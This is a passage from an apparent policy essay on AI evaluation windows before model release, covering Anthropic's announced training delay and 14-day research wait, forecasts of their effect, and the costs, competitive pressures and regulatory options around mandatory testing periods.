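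Other recent proposals add waiting time earlier in a model's development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws to slow the development of the most capable models and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. Amodei is mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human involvement.

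*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes passages on two waiting periods. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable, a policy the company calls an experiment. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen.

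Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

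Anthropic had not yet trained the model, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company had given no launch date for it and that its current models stayed on sale. Some coverage still described the delay as a delayed release. Nolan (2026) used the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a pause in the release of the company's latest model.

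The confusion is understandable, because the essay also mentions a real release delay. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had separately limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. Of these measures, the classifier pause is the most relevant to release-day pressure, because it ends when the filters are good enough and there is no set date to meet. However, outsiders can't see how good the filters have to be.

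The 14-day wait would help much less with a launch. It restricts only what Anthropic's researchers do with a model, so the company could obey it and still release the model to customers on the third day. It might help indirectly, because researchers who are impatient to use a new model press for quick clearance, and for two weeks they would have no reason to. The safety testers would benefit only if they had the model during that time and nobody had already set a launch date.

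Delaying pretraining could make a rushed launch more likely. If a company has promised a model for June and starts training it six weeks late, planning backward from the launch date takes those six weeks from the end of the project, when testing happens. Anthropic hasn't announced a launch date, so its delay doesn't yet cut into testing time. It has also said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the new start date is conditional, at least officially.

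The waits seem to have a modest effect for their intended purpose. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. It estimates that a 60-day wait before each new model could be used for research would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers continue using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay would have an effect of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The two analyses agree on the 14-day wait, but this is weak confirmation because both use the same forecasting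 model.

Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop altogether. Lifland also wants much longer waits, but sees some value in practising with a short one.

### The case against waiting

Delay has a price, and a longer window is not always worth it. In the invented project, waiting for the full 30 days of testing raises the chance of finding a serious flaw from 30% to 78%. The benefit of waiting is roughly:

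chance that there is a flaw × 0.48 × harm the flaw would do

If one version in ten has such a flaw and each day of delay does 1 unit of harm, the 23 extra days are worthwhile when the flaw would do more than about 480 units. Another 23 days would raise the chance of finding it only to 93%, so they would be worthwhile only if the flaw would do more than about 1,500 units. The window should therefore be longer when a flaw could do more harm. A minor update to a photo editor might not justify even the first delay, while a model that could help someone make a weapon might justify both.

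A delay may also harm a company less than managers fear. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors therefore don't always punish a company for announcing a delay. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers one day's trading less than two weeks after the company went public, and the delay withdrew nothing customers were already paying for.

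Competition is a more serious difficulty. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. An evaluation window is much shorter than a pause, but Lotz quotes Amodei calling even six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that adds four weeks of testing to every release could give up a good part of its lead.

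The scheduling rules above don't remove this pressure when only one company adopts them. A minimum window for every company would help, because they would all wait and the order of their releases would change little. The EU code comes closest to this, although signing it is voluntary. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further with what he calls release gate regulation, under which regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a risky model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more testing or better safeguards. The burden of proof would stay with the company, whatever its rivals were doing. Regulators would still face date pressures of their own, as the December drug approvals show.

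A gate can also become a routine that people complete without learning anything from it. NASA had elaborate reviews before both shuttle accidents. A company can test for this by planting a known fault in a version and checking whether testers find it and reviewers act on it. If the faulty version still passes, more days of the same testing are unlikely to help much.

Finally, a minimum testing window can become a deadline in practice. If the minimum is 20 days, planners will tend to schedule the launch for day 21, and then testers can have no more than 20 days. Carpenter and colleagues found that formal deadlines made the FDA's approvals pile up just before them. Those deadlines required reviewers to finish by a certain day, whereas a minimum window only forbids finishing early and lets testers take longer if they need to. To keep the launch date from removing that extra time, evaluators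 could estimate how long their tests will take, with 20 days as the least they may ask for. They could do this before the final version arrives, and the company could wait for their report before booking the venue.
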